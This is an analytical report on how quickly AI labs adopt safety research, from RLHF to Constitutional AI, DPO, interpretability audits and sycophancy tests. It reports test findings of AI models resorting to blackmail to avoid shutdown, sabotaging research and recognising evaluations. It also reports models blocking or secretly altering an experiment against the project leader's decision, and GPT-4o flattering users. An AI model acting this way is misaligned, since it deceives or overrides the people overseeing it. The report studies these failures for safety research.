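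Measured to November 2022, the lag for the March 2022 technical paper is no longer negative, because the paper came out nearly nine months before the first product known to use the method it describes.

ChatGPT came out in the same month as text-davinci-003, so the figure is the same for either. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the methods in the InstructGPT paper but collected the data differently.

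### Why it took so long

Learning from human preferences took 65 months to reach a product. The first result with language models came 27 months after the original method, the better summaries came 12 months later, and the product came 26 months after that.

Christiano had expected the first of these stages to go much faster. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and hoped to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Amplification is a more ambitious scheme in which AI systems help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. He now says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

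Part of the reason was that the language models of 2017 were too weak and the infrastructure was missing. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the right place to work, and he started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of the software for training and running large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble collecting feedback continuously. Continuous feedback had prevented the strange behavior in Pong and gave better summaries, so they built a system that collected comparisons and trained the reward model and the language model at the same time. A bug in any part broke the whole process. By the time the system identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They concluded that collecting feedback in large batches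 would be better, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

The last 26 months are harder to explain, since Christiano thought the method was nearly ready at the start of that period. Computing power was not the obstacle, because training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

RLHF made the model worse on some standard tests, such as translating French into English and answering questions about a passage. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that a high tax may keep companies from adopting a technique. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training.

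The team also changed repeatedly. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. Some members began applying the results to products, and this effort grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, replaced him. Christiano does not estimate how much these changes delayed the work, and Irving's arrival may well have sped it up.

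OpenAI may also have felt little urgency because simpler methods already gave customers much of the benefit. Within four months of the better summaries, it was beta testing a model trained on demonstrations. Part of the final delay may therefore have been a reasonable choice rather than a failure to act, although OpenAI has not published its reasons.

OpenAI had no commercial language model until June 2020, when it opened its GPT-3 platform to customers. At least three of the five and a half years counted from 2017 therefore passed before it could have used the method in such a product.

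This was an easy case in one respect, because several people who developed the method also worked on the product. But successors such as Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization (which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model) could build on models and experience that did not exist in 2017.

### Would companies have adopted it anyway?

How long research takes to reach a product can differ from how much sooner it leads to adoption. Suppose that without the early work at OpenAI and DeepMind, some company would have released the first RLHF product in November 2023. The research would then have brought adoption forward by 12 months, even though it took 65 months to reach a product.

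Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in early 2023, mainly about whether RLHF had done harm by speeding up AI development. The answer depends on what would have happened without RLHF.

Christiano thinks companies were certain to adopt RLHF eventually. His team worked on it before it was commercially important, and he expects that others would have done so once it was. He believes John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. He thinks Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have started working on language models after GPT-3's success and tried RLHF or something equally good. If companies had not adopted RLHF, Christiano thinks the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

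Habryka replied that other companies had shown little sign of doing this. GPT-3 had been available for a long time before ChatGPT, yet Anthropic was the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system. He did not count Anthropic as independent because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also discounted Schulman, arguing that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had warned that it would speed up commercialization.

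The research record partly supports Christiano. Ziegler and colleagues cite concurrent work by Florian Böhm and others, who also learned a reward function from human ratings of summaries and trained a model on it. Academic work on similar ideas goes back to 2009, so someone would very likely have discovered the method anyway. But a published method can go unused for years, so this record is much weaker evidence that a company would have used it in a product by 2022.

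They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Habryka called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He argued that writing good example conversations would have taken much more work, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over what the chatbot said, including the kind of controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

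Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved significantly since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, the ease of trying it and people's surprise at progress they had not noticed. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Comparisons suggest that RLHF made a real difference, though perhaps not a decisive one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model that had only imitated human-written answers. Text-davinci-002 is a stronger comparison because it had also learned from top-rated outputs. Christiano says the head-to-head tests he has seen show real but modest gains for text-davinci-003 over text-davinci-002. Those gains may not all come from RLHF, since OpenAI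 could have used different data for the two models.

Average quality may be the wrong measure for a product that millions of people will try to provoke. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued from this that supervised training was not good enough for a commercial chatbot. Others pointed out that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly even by the standards of supervised training, and that it could search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about what a careful company could have achieved without RLHF.

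If Christiano is right, the early research probably sped up RLHF by less than the 65 months might suggest, because commercial pressure would have produced the method once language models were good enough. Customers would also have lost little while they waited, since imitation gave them most of the benefit. If Habryka is right, the research brought forward both RLHF and a commercially viable chatbot, perhaps by years. He considers that harmful, because he thinks ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI development and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. Neither estimates how many months earlier RLHF arrived because of the research.

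Christiano's main defense of starting early is that it let researchers move on sooner to harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. But he concedes that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected some of them to show interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and now thinks he was off by a factor of about 100. He thinks the strongest argument against the early work's impact is that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

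## Have later safety techniques reached deployed models faster?

Some later safety techniques reached products much faster than RLHF did. Anthropic released Claude three months after publishing Constitutional AI, whereas RLHF took 65 months from its first paper to a product. But in the fastest cases a company used its own research, sometimes before publishing it. There is far less evidence on how quickly labs adopt methods from universities or competitors.

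### The dated cases

In Constitutional AI, a model first revises its own answers according to written principles and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a model, instead of people, compares pairs of answers, following instructions such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and the reward model learns from its choices. Anthropic (2023) reported that hired raters found the resulting models more helpful and less harmful than models trained with standard RLHF. The models were also less evasive and often explained their refusals.

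The three-month lag is probably right, but no document from the time states it outright. Anthropic dates the Constitutional AI paper 15 December 2022. It announced Claude on 14 March 2023 in *Introducing Claude*, after a few months of closed testing with partner companies, but did not name the method. Anthropic wrote years later, when it published a new constitution for Claude, that it began training Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. If the March release was not one of those models, the lag could be up to a year. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed developers' disclosures about their alignment methods and found no documentation for the first Claude beyond two research papers from 2022.

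Researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without RLHF's separate reward model, in 2023. It starts from the penalized reward that OpenAI used in its early language experiments, r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], where π is the model in training and ρ the original model. A model earns the most penalized reward on average if it gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp [r(x, y) / β]. Rearranging this gives the reward that the model's own probabilities imply, which is β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when two answers compete, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

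P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp [−β (log [π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − log [π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)])])

Training raises this probability for the answers that people preferred. Suppose β is 1 and the model has become twice as likely as the original to give answer A and half as likely to give answer B. The predicted probability that people prefer A is then 80%. DPO also needs no reinforcement learning, so a company that uses it avoids building much of the software that OpenAI's team needed for RLHF. Chalkidis quotes a 2024 paper in which the French company Mistral AI says it trained its model Mixtral-Instruct with DPO.

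| Technique | Published | First documented use in a released model | Lag in months | Inventor and adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 | Same (OpenAI, with DeepMind) |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Probably 3 | Same (Anthropic) |
| Direct preference optimization | 2023 | Mixtral-Instruct, described in a 2024 paper | Under 24 | Different (Stanford and Mistral AI) |
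| Training on ethical advice and on documents about Claude's constitution | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, before publication | Negative | Same (Anthropic) |

The drop from 65 months to three exaggerates the change, because the two counts start at different stages of research. RLHF's count starts with work on simulated robots and Atari games, when no language model was good enough to sell. The Constitutional AI paper described a method that already worked on a large language assistant. RLHF's lag was nearly nine months if counted from the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's closest equivalent. A drop from nearly nine months to three is still an improvement, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

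### Interpretability in audits

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Labs can use the methods they develop to audit a model before release without changing how it is trained, so such an audit is the natural point at which to count the research as adopted.

One of the field's main tools is the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each number typically helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction tends to produce features that people can interpret. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through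 Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers estimated which features had influenced the model's behavior.

Google DeepMind came to view the same tool less favorably. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalog of the field, lists a progress report in which the company's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith, 2025) describes the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could help solve directly. Measuring months to first use would count sparse autoencoders as a success because Anthropic uses them, but would not reflect DeepMind's disappointing results.

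Interpretability has been useful for judging whether other safety tests can be trusted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against its developers' intentions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, attributes this to the model recognizing when it was being tested. The speaker credits Anthropic's interpretability researchers with influential work on this awareness.

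Another tool, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and can flag attempts at misuse. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe on every request adds almost no computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published very similar designs for production-ready probes in January 2026. Because the labs arrived at the design separately, the second lab's use of it doesn't show how fast research travels between them. A later issue considers a newer method, based on models' ability to report on their own internals, good enough for audits before release if other evidence confirms its results.

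In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their output. Another is a growing number of incidents that need investigating, including cyberattacks by AI models on real systems.

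This shift would shorten the average lag even if labs became no better at adopting research. A team that selects projects it can use within 18 months will have few projects with five-year lags, so a later study of its successes will find that adoption has become fast. Research that needs longer to mature would be missing from the average because nobody started it.

### How Anthropic responded to blackmail in tests

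Anthropic's response to blackmail by its models is an unusually well-documented case of a lab finding a problem, researching it and changing its products. In 2025, the company published tests that placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In the best-known test, the model handles email showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Chalkidis dates the Claude 4 models to May 2025.

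In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or had failed to suppress something the models had learned from internet text. They concluded that the failure to suppress it was largely to blame. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own and used tools. They think the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude.

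The team first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation. The training had surprisingly little effect.

Training on better explanations helped more. The team generated new responses while instructing the model to consider honesty, rules and human oversight, then deleted that instruction before training. In these responses, the model discussed why misbehaving would be wrong, whereas in the original transcripts it had often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

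The most efficient data resembled the tests much less. In the team's "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude replies that people who know the grid should choose the threshold and suggests ways to speed up their decisions. Claude produced such answers by writing a draft and then revising it to fit its constitution more closely.

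The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Models process text as word fragments called tokens.

| Additional training data | Million tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with responses that resist | 30 | 15% |
| Honeypots, with responses that also explain why | about 29 | 3% |
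| A larger set of the same | about 85 | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1% |

Rewriting the answers was the most important step in making the advice dataset. When the team skipped it, the rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

Training on the advice dataset also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behavior, while training on honeypots did not. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly on scenarios that resemble the test. Such training can remove the measured behavior without fixing the underlying problem, and the company then loses a test that might have revealed that problem.

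Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Opus 4.5 was the first model to receive the broader training.

That training also included documents written to resemble ordinary internet text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which is now a long explanation of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, few of them related to blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as handling self-criticism calmly, but concede that any stories about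 kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

The team then checked whether reinforcement learning would undo the gains. They gave several copies of a small model different initial training, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The copies that started out better behaved remained so. In another experiment, the team added descriptions of tools to chat exercises that didn't require any, and scores on the honeypot tests improved slightly faster.

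Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence for the new methods than they seem, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 itself on similar scenarios. Anthropic also withheld the full results for an expanded version of the tests from its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often remarked that it was in a test, so its behavior there might not represent how it would act in a real situation.

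The first remedy reached customers within about six months, since Sonnet 4.5 was available by the December 2025 talk. Anthropic then used the broader methods in Opus 4.5 and two later models before Kutasov and colleagues published them in May 2026, so the lag from publication to use is negative. The lag from Claude 4's release to the broader fix is positive but less than a year, and only this lag measures how quickly the company dealt with the problem.

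Few findings reach deployed models under such favorable conditions. Anthropic discovered the fault in its own product, assigned researchers to fix it and trained its next models itself. The test had also drawn wide attention. An outside researcher who found a subtler fault would first have to persuade the company that it mattered.

### Inside one company and between companies

Companies can use their own alignment research quickly partly because it applies to post-training, the last stage before release, which turns a model trained on internet text into an assistant. RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* calls post-training the quickest place to add a new feature, because training is faster and cheaper there. RLHF, Constitutional AI, DPO and the advice dataset all belong to this stage. A method that required a company to repeat its main training run, or to slow down its product,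 could take much longer to reach deployed models, but none of the dated cases involves such a method.

Character training reached deployed models before much research on it was published. Anthropic added it to Claude 3, released in March 2024, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It uses a variant of Constitutional AI in which the model writes requests relevant to a trait, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they express it. Stronger character appeared in other companies' models over the following months. RLHF Book still describes the subject as effectively unstudied in public, and suggests that companies currently value RLHF and related methods more for performance than for safety. If so, the rapid adoption of these methods is a poor guide to how fast a safeguard with no commercial benefit would spread.

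DPO went from a university to a company in under two years, but it was unusually easy to adopt. It solved a problem that companies already wanted to solve, it had fewer parts than the method they were using, and engineers could try it on comparisons they had already collected. The case shows that a method developed outside a company doesn't have to take long to reach it.

OpenAI's test of another group's method shows that a lab can quickly try outside research and still have reason not to adopt it. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on documents about well-behaved AIs made models better aligned. By March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had tested this on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, trained another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third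 neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

The versions ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on less related tests. The two versions trained on documents behaved similarly in most chat tests, and all three had about the same average score when acting as agents. OpenAI concluded that the documents had not meaningfully improved the model's alignment. In a dataset of adoption lags, this finding would appear as unused, with its lag still growing, even though OpenAI had examined the idea within three months and had a good reason to wait.

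OpenAI's result seems to contradict Anthropic's success with documents, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Both used roughly 300 million tokens or more, but Anthropic's documents discussed a specific constitution in many formats, and Anthropic then trained its models to be harmless. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios from one dataset and left out safety training to isolate the scenarios' effect. OpenAI's documents showing good behavior did produce better results than those showing bad behavior in a few tests, including one for blackmail, the behavior for which Anthropic reports its large improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results because their models and training differ. A company therefore has to repeat much of the research before it can safely use a competitor's method, which delays adoption.

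It is also harder to observe when one company adopts another's method. Chalkidis finds that developers have become less open about their alignment data in recent work, so a rival may adopt a published method without anyone outside knowing. *Current AI safety techniques?*, a question on the forum LessWrong from around 2023, tried to list what labs were using. The person who asked it could not tell whether Anthropic trained its products on attacks collected from testers, although the company had published a paper about doing so in 2022. If companies keep disclosing less, recent lags will look longer than they are or will be missing from the record.

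The evidence shows only that a lab with a product, a working training process and its own researchers can now put an alignment method into a model within months. Almost all the cases are successes at one company, so they are weak evidence of how quickly labs adopt findings from elsewhere. DPO is the only outside method here with a dated use in a released model, and its lag is known only to within two years.

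### Techniques that fall short after adoption

Deploying a technique quickly has little value if it fails outside the situations in which its developers tested it. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, at the same company, were more optimistic seven months earlier. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training failed to carry over and claimed only that some other kinds did better.

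Later tests found new problems in models that no longer resorted to blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for harmful behavior in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, a model working on an AI research project objects to an experiment, but the project leader decides to go ahead. Five Claude models, all from Opus 4.5 onward, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs and told the team what they had done each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

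Lynch and colleagues designed the simulation to provoke failures and refined it mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates don't show how often such behavior occurs in real use. The simulation does show that a model with a perfect score on blackmail tests can still override the people in charge in other ways, although open interference is easier to correct than blackmail or secret sabotage.

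Companies can also make mistakes in carrying out a practice they have adopted. Many safety researchers want labs to avoid rewarding or penalizing a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving badly. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed this reasoning to the training signal in several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not yet decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

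## Which findings have companies been slow to adopt, and why?

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers had measured it by December 2022, but more than two years later OpenAI still had no launch test for it. In April 2025, the company released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. Labs can put their own alignment research into products within months, but this finding came mostly from a competitor.

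### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography that hinted at the user's opinions, then asked them questions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that matched those opinions more than 90% of the time. RLHF did not remove this tendency, known as sycophancy. In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reported it in five commercial and open assistants, including two of OpenAI's. The study also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which is a likely cause of sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic led both studies.

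OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault reached customers anyway. The company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

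None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Other staff were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

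Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and the small group of customers who tried it first seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to finding this fault, since a sycophantic model will do well on a measure of user approval. Eighteen months earlier, Sharma and colleagues had given companies a reason to expect this.

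Once customers had the update, OpenAI moved fast. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the usage data looked good.

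OpenAI announced the tests about 28 months after the 2022 paper and 18 months after the 2023 paper. Both lags are minimums, because OpenAI did not say when the tests first ran. The lags would be shorter if measured to a written principle instead of a test, since the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the failed update.

### Which flaws companies ask to hear about

Many software companies publish a vulnerability-disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers how to report security flaws and which flaws qualify. Some pay for reports through bug bounty programs. The date a policy first mentions a kind of attack can serve as a rough end point for measuring how long research on that attack took to reach the company.

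Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. For the companies that did, they used archived web pages and change logs to trace 205 changes between 2018 and 2025. They compared the results with academic papers and 320 publicly reported AI incidents.

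| Subject | Earlier research or incident | First policy found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaws of any kind | Incidents reported from 2012 | Tripadvisor, December 2018 | About 6 years |
| Model extraction: copying a private model by querying it | Attack published in 2016 | Google and Microsoft, 2023 | About 7 years |
| Prompt injection: hiding instructions in text that a model reads | Related attacks studied by 2019 | Asana, 2020 | About 1 year |

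Two of these rows need correcting or qualifying. Tripadvisor's policy mentioned AI only to exclude it, so the gap before a company first invited reports about AI is longer than six years. The date for Asana is probably wrong, because Piao and colleagues give both March and June 2020 for a note on "prompt injection", a term that Simon Willison coined in September 2022. The delay for attacks on language models may still have been short, because these attacks became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and seven companies updated their policies in 2023.

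Piao and colleagues caution that their comparison with research and incidents is less precise than the rest of their study. The early papers may not describe exactly the same flaws that companies later listed, and the incident database depends on what journalists and the public notice. A policy may also cover AI under general terms without mentioning it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI. The seven years for model extraction therefore measure how long companies took to put their position in writing, and the companies may have been defending against the attack well before that.

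The policies show more clearly which problems companies want reported. Of the ten that mentioned model extraction, nine accepted reports of it. Only three of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and only one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations. Extraction threatens the company's own property, as Google notes in its policy, while the harm from a jailbreak or a false answer usually falls on someone else. But extraction is also easier to define and verify, so self-interest may not be the only reason. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them.

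### Safety practices that competitors already have

Some safety practices have spread slowly even though at least one company has committed to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

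The team also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. That is three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score. These appear to be SaferAI's latest figures.

| Part of the framework | Best practice from any company | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
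| Identification: finding and modeling risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 39% | 17% |

Companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and neither makes a chatbot less useful, so immature science can't explain the governance gap at AI companies. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Scores for risk analysis are also low, with even the best practices reaching only 39%, but the reason there is probably that nobody yet knows how to quantify the risks well.

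The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues also concede that scoring takes judgment and that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification, so time alone doesn't guarantee adoption.

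The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader and more recent rating published in July, also puts Anthropic first with a mediocre mark. It grades companies on the American school scale, where 4.0 is an A. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The index covers more than frameworks, including documented harms, so these scores can't show whether the frameworks have improved since SaferAI's study.

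### Pressure and inconvenience

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that reported that Anthropic had accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, has a simple model in which a lab adopts a safety technique when the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure might come from customers, journalists, regulators or the lab's own staff. A technique might be inconvenient because it makes the product worse, delays the launch, adds computing costs or gives engineers a new rule to follow.

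The sycophancy case fits this explanation well. Two research papers put little pressure on OpenAI to add a sycophancy test, which would have been inconvenient because it could stop an update customers liked. The test would have been about as inconvenient in 2023 as in 2025, but a public failure in a product with 500 million weekly users raised the pressure, and OpenAI announced the test within a week.

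However, the model is too flexible to prove much. Nobody measures pressure and inconvenience separately, so people can explain any lab's decision afterwards by saying that one exceeded the other. The model is more useful for comparing techniques that address the same risk. If two work equally well, the one that is less inconvenient for the company should spread first. Activation probes have an advantage here over any safeguard that needs a second large model to check every answer, because they reuse calculations the AI model already makes.

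Harm to the product is the most familiar inconvenience of adopting a finding, but the frameworks suggest that companies also avoid limits on their later decisions. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and few make clear who has the final say. A firm commitment would require no spending when published, but it would limit what managers could do later, perhaps during a race with a competitor. They may dislike that more than a modest expense.

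Commercial incentives also influence which problems a lab studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias. It also found little research on persuasive and addictive features, which are closely related to sycophancy. A company with few researchers on a subject has few people who could turn an outside finding into a launch test. However, the study counts publications, and labs may investigate problems in their own products without publishing anything.

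An older study shows how quickly such maps go out of date. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three neglected subjects that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more incentive to study: the safety of many AI systems interacting, systems designed from the start to be provably safe, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Model organisms are no longer a good example of neglect, since OpenAI has deliberately trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs.

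Staff time probably matters too, but there is much less evidence about it. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its experts spent significant time with each new model before launch. Every additional test takes up more of those experts' time. OpenAI says it did not specifically ask its testers to look for sycophancy before the April update, and that some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Piao and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies lack a way to report flaws because they are young and put growth ahead of security procedures.

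Outsiders also can't see most of what they would need to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside testers often received only the final model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to warnings. Apollo's example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test.

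Outside researchers' poor access to companies' models slows adoption because they can't show that a finding applies to a company's next model. The company has to repeat the work itself, and it may not think that worthwhile. Piao and colleagues mention a research team that told several companies that a single invisible character could fool their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

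### What companies say in reply

Companies can reasonably argue that many proposed safeguards are unproven at the scale of a commercial product or would make the product less useful. OpenAI's disappointing test of training on documents about well-behaved AIs supports the first point. A company that adopted every promising safeguard would ship many that don't work.

The disclosure policies contain similar arguments. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argues that flaws in a model are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. GitHub accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Five companies exclude problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and such problems are common with models that give a different answer each time.

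These arguments are better reasons not to promise a fix than not to collect reports or run tests. Anthropic expanded its bug bounty program to jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, reasoning that safeguards improve with attention even if they never become perfect. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in 2023 without changing its model, and might have learned which updates were worth delaying. The arguments also don't apply to the governance practices in SaferAI's study, which at least one competitor had already adopted on paper.

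Usefulness is also harder to judge than the defense implies. Customers in OpenAI's trial preferred the sycophantic model, so by that measure a safeguard against sycophancy would have made the product worse. OpenAI later concluded that it had misinterpreted this preference.

### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI's promise to let behavioral problems block a launch could shorten the delay in adopting findings about problems like sycophancy, because a test that can stop a release is harder to ignore than a research paper. Public ratings might also help. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises, which is the largest recent change.

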